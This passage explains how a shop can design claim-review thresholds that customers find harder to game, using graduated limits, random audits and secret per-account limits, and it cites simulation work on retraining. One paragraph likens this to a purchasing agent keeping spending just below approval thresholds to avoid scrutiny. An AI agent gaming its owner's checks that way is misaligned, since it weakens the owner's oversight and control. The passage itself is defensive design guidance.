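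The shop could estimate responses more cheaply from the experiment with limits of $400 and $500, which would show how far customers are willing to lower a claim. Guesses may also help a little. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people to predict how Kenyans would respond to the rewards. The costs implied by their answers correlated only 0.30 with the measured ones. In simulations, rules based on these guesses did much better than the standard rule for one of two traits and about the same for the other.

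Many operators instead retrain their rules whenever people start to game them. In one of the paper's simulations, the retrained rule always fitted the latest data well but failed as soon as people responded to it. After a thousand rounds, retraining was still alternating between two bad rules, and its squared error in use was more than a hundred times that of the robust rule. The shop would make the same mistake if it lowered its limit from $500 to $475 and then to $450, each time because requests clustered just below the current limit.

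### Changing what the threshold does

The shop can leave the threshold alone and measure something that customers find harder to change. Operators often drop features that people can easily fake. Björkegren and colleagues found in simulations that this made rules harder to manipulate but discarded useful information, and that giving such features less weight worked better. Customers can easily change the amount they claim, but the price of the order and the courier's delivery record are almost impossible to alter afterwards.

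If the shop sent every claim on an order of $500 or more to the employee, a customer with a $530 order would gain nothing by claiming $490. But a customer who wants $40 for a scratch on a $530 table would also have to wait. A reasonable compromise for orders of $500 or more is to review only claims for more than half the price. Customers would still have a smaller incentive to claim just under half, but most of those whose goods are completely broken would lose too much money by doing so.

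The shop can safely disclose the per-order totals it already needs for catching split claims, because customers who know about them still gain nothing by dividing a claim. The totals don't help against shading or a single invented claim.

The shop can also make the treatment change more gradually. It could pay the first $500 of any claim at once and have the employee review the claim before paying the rest. A customer with $510 of damage would receive $500 immediately and wait only for the last $10. This turns the notch into something closer to a kink, and gives honest customers almost no reason to shade their claims below $500.

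However, the shop would then pay part of every large false claim before anyone had reviewed it. If 5 per cent of claims above $500 are false, it would pay out up to $25,000 for every 1,000 such claims, and might never recover some of that money. Dishonest customers who know the limit can already get nearly $500 by claiming $499.99, so the extra loss comes from those who don't know it. The shop could reduce this loss by offering the advance only to accounts with a long, uneventful history.

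A purchasing agent cannot buy part of a television campaign, but its owner can add requirements in steps as the price rises. The agent might have to record a reason for purchases above $10,000, obtain a second quote above $15,000 and ask a manager above $20,000. The agent then gains less by staying below any one threshold than it would if a single threshold separated no scrutiny from full review, but the owner has three thresholds to watch.

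Random review below the threshold gives every claim some chance of being checked. If the employee checks one in ten of the 1,470 claims between $475 and $500, the 147 reviews cost about $3,700 at $25 each. If 11 per cent of these claims are false, the reviews find about 16 false claims, worth roughly $7,900. The review rate should rise smoothly with the amount, because a sudden jump at $475 would create another threshold. Claims well below $475 need only a low rate, because reviewing them costs more than it saves.

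Reviewing one claim in ten is a weak deterrent. A customer with a false $499.99 claim still gains about $450 on average, so the attempt is worthwhile unless they expect to lose more than about $4,500 if caught. The main benefit is that the shop learns how many claims below the threshold are false without relying on any curve, because it picks the claims at random. A filter's operator can do the same by sending a random sample of allowed messages to a second model.

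### Less gaming to see

Choices that make a threshold harder to game also make gaming harder to detect. If one customer in five knows the published $500 limit and would give up as much as $20 to skip review, about 40 claims will move to just under $500. Ignoring price endings such as $499.99, the shop would normally expect ten claims between $499 and $500, so 50 would clearly stand out.

Now suppose the limit is secret, and the same share of customers act on guesses spread evenly between $400 and $500, each moving a claim from just above their guess to just below it. Claims entering and leaving each part of the range largely cancel out, so the histogram looks almost the same as it would without gaming. Most of this gaming does the shop no harm, because the claims would have been under $500 anyway. But customers with false claims can choose a safer amount, such as $300, and blend in with the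 ordinary claims.

If a shop hides its limit and the cluster of claims just below it disappears, the shop cannot conclude that false claims have fallen. It needs other evidence, such as random reviews, mismatches between claims and orders, and links between accounts.

The shop can recover some of the pattern by randomly assigning each account a secret limit of, say, $450, $475, $500 or $525, and counting the claims in the $25 range below each account's limit. Accounts with the other limits face the same prices, so their claims show how many to expect in that range. With ten claims per dollar, the shop would expect about 250 claims in those ranges, and it would detect an excess of about 45 claims 80 per cent of the time.

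Such an excess should appear only if customers have learned their limits, perhaps by probing or from an employee. If customers in all four groups instead cluster below the same amount, they are probably following a rumour, and the shop can look for its source. The drawback, as in the experiment with two limits, is that the shop treats identical customers differently.
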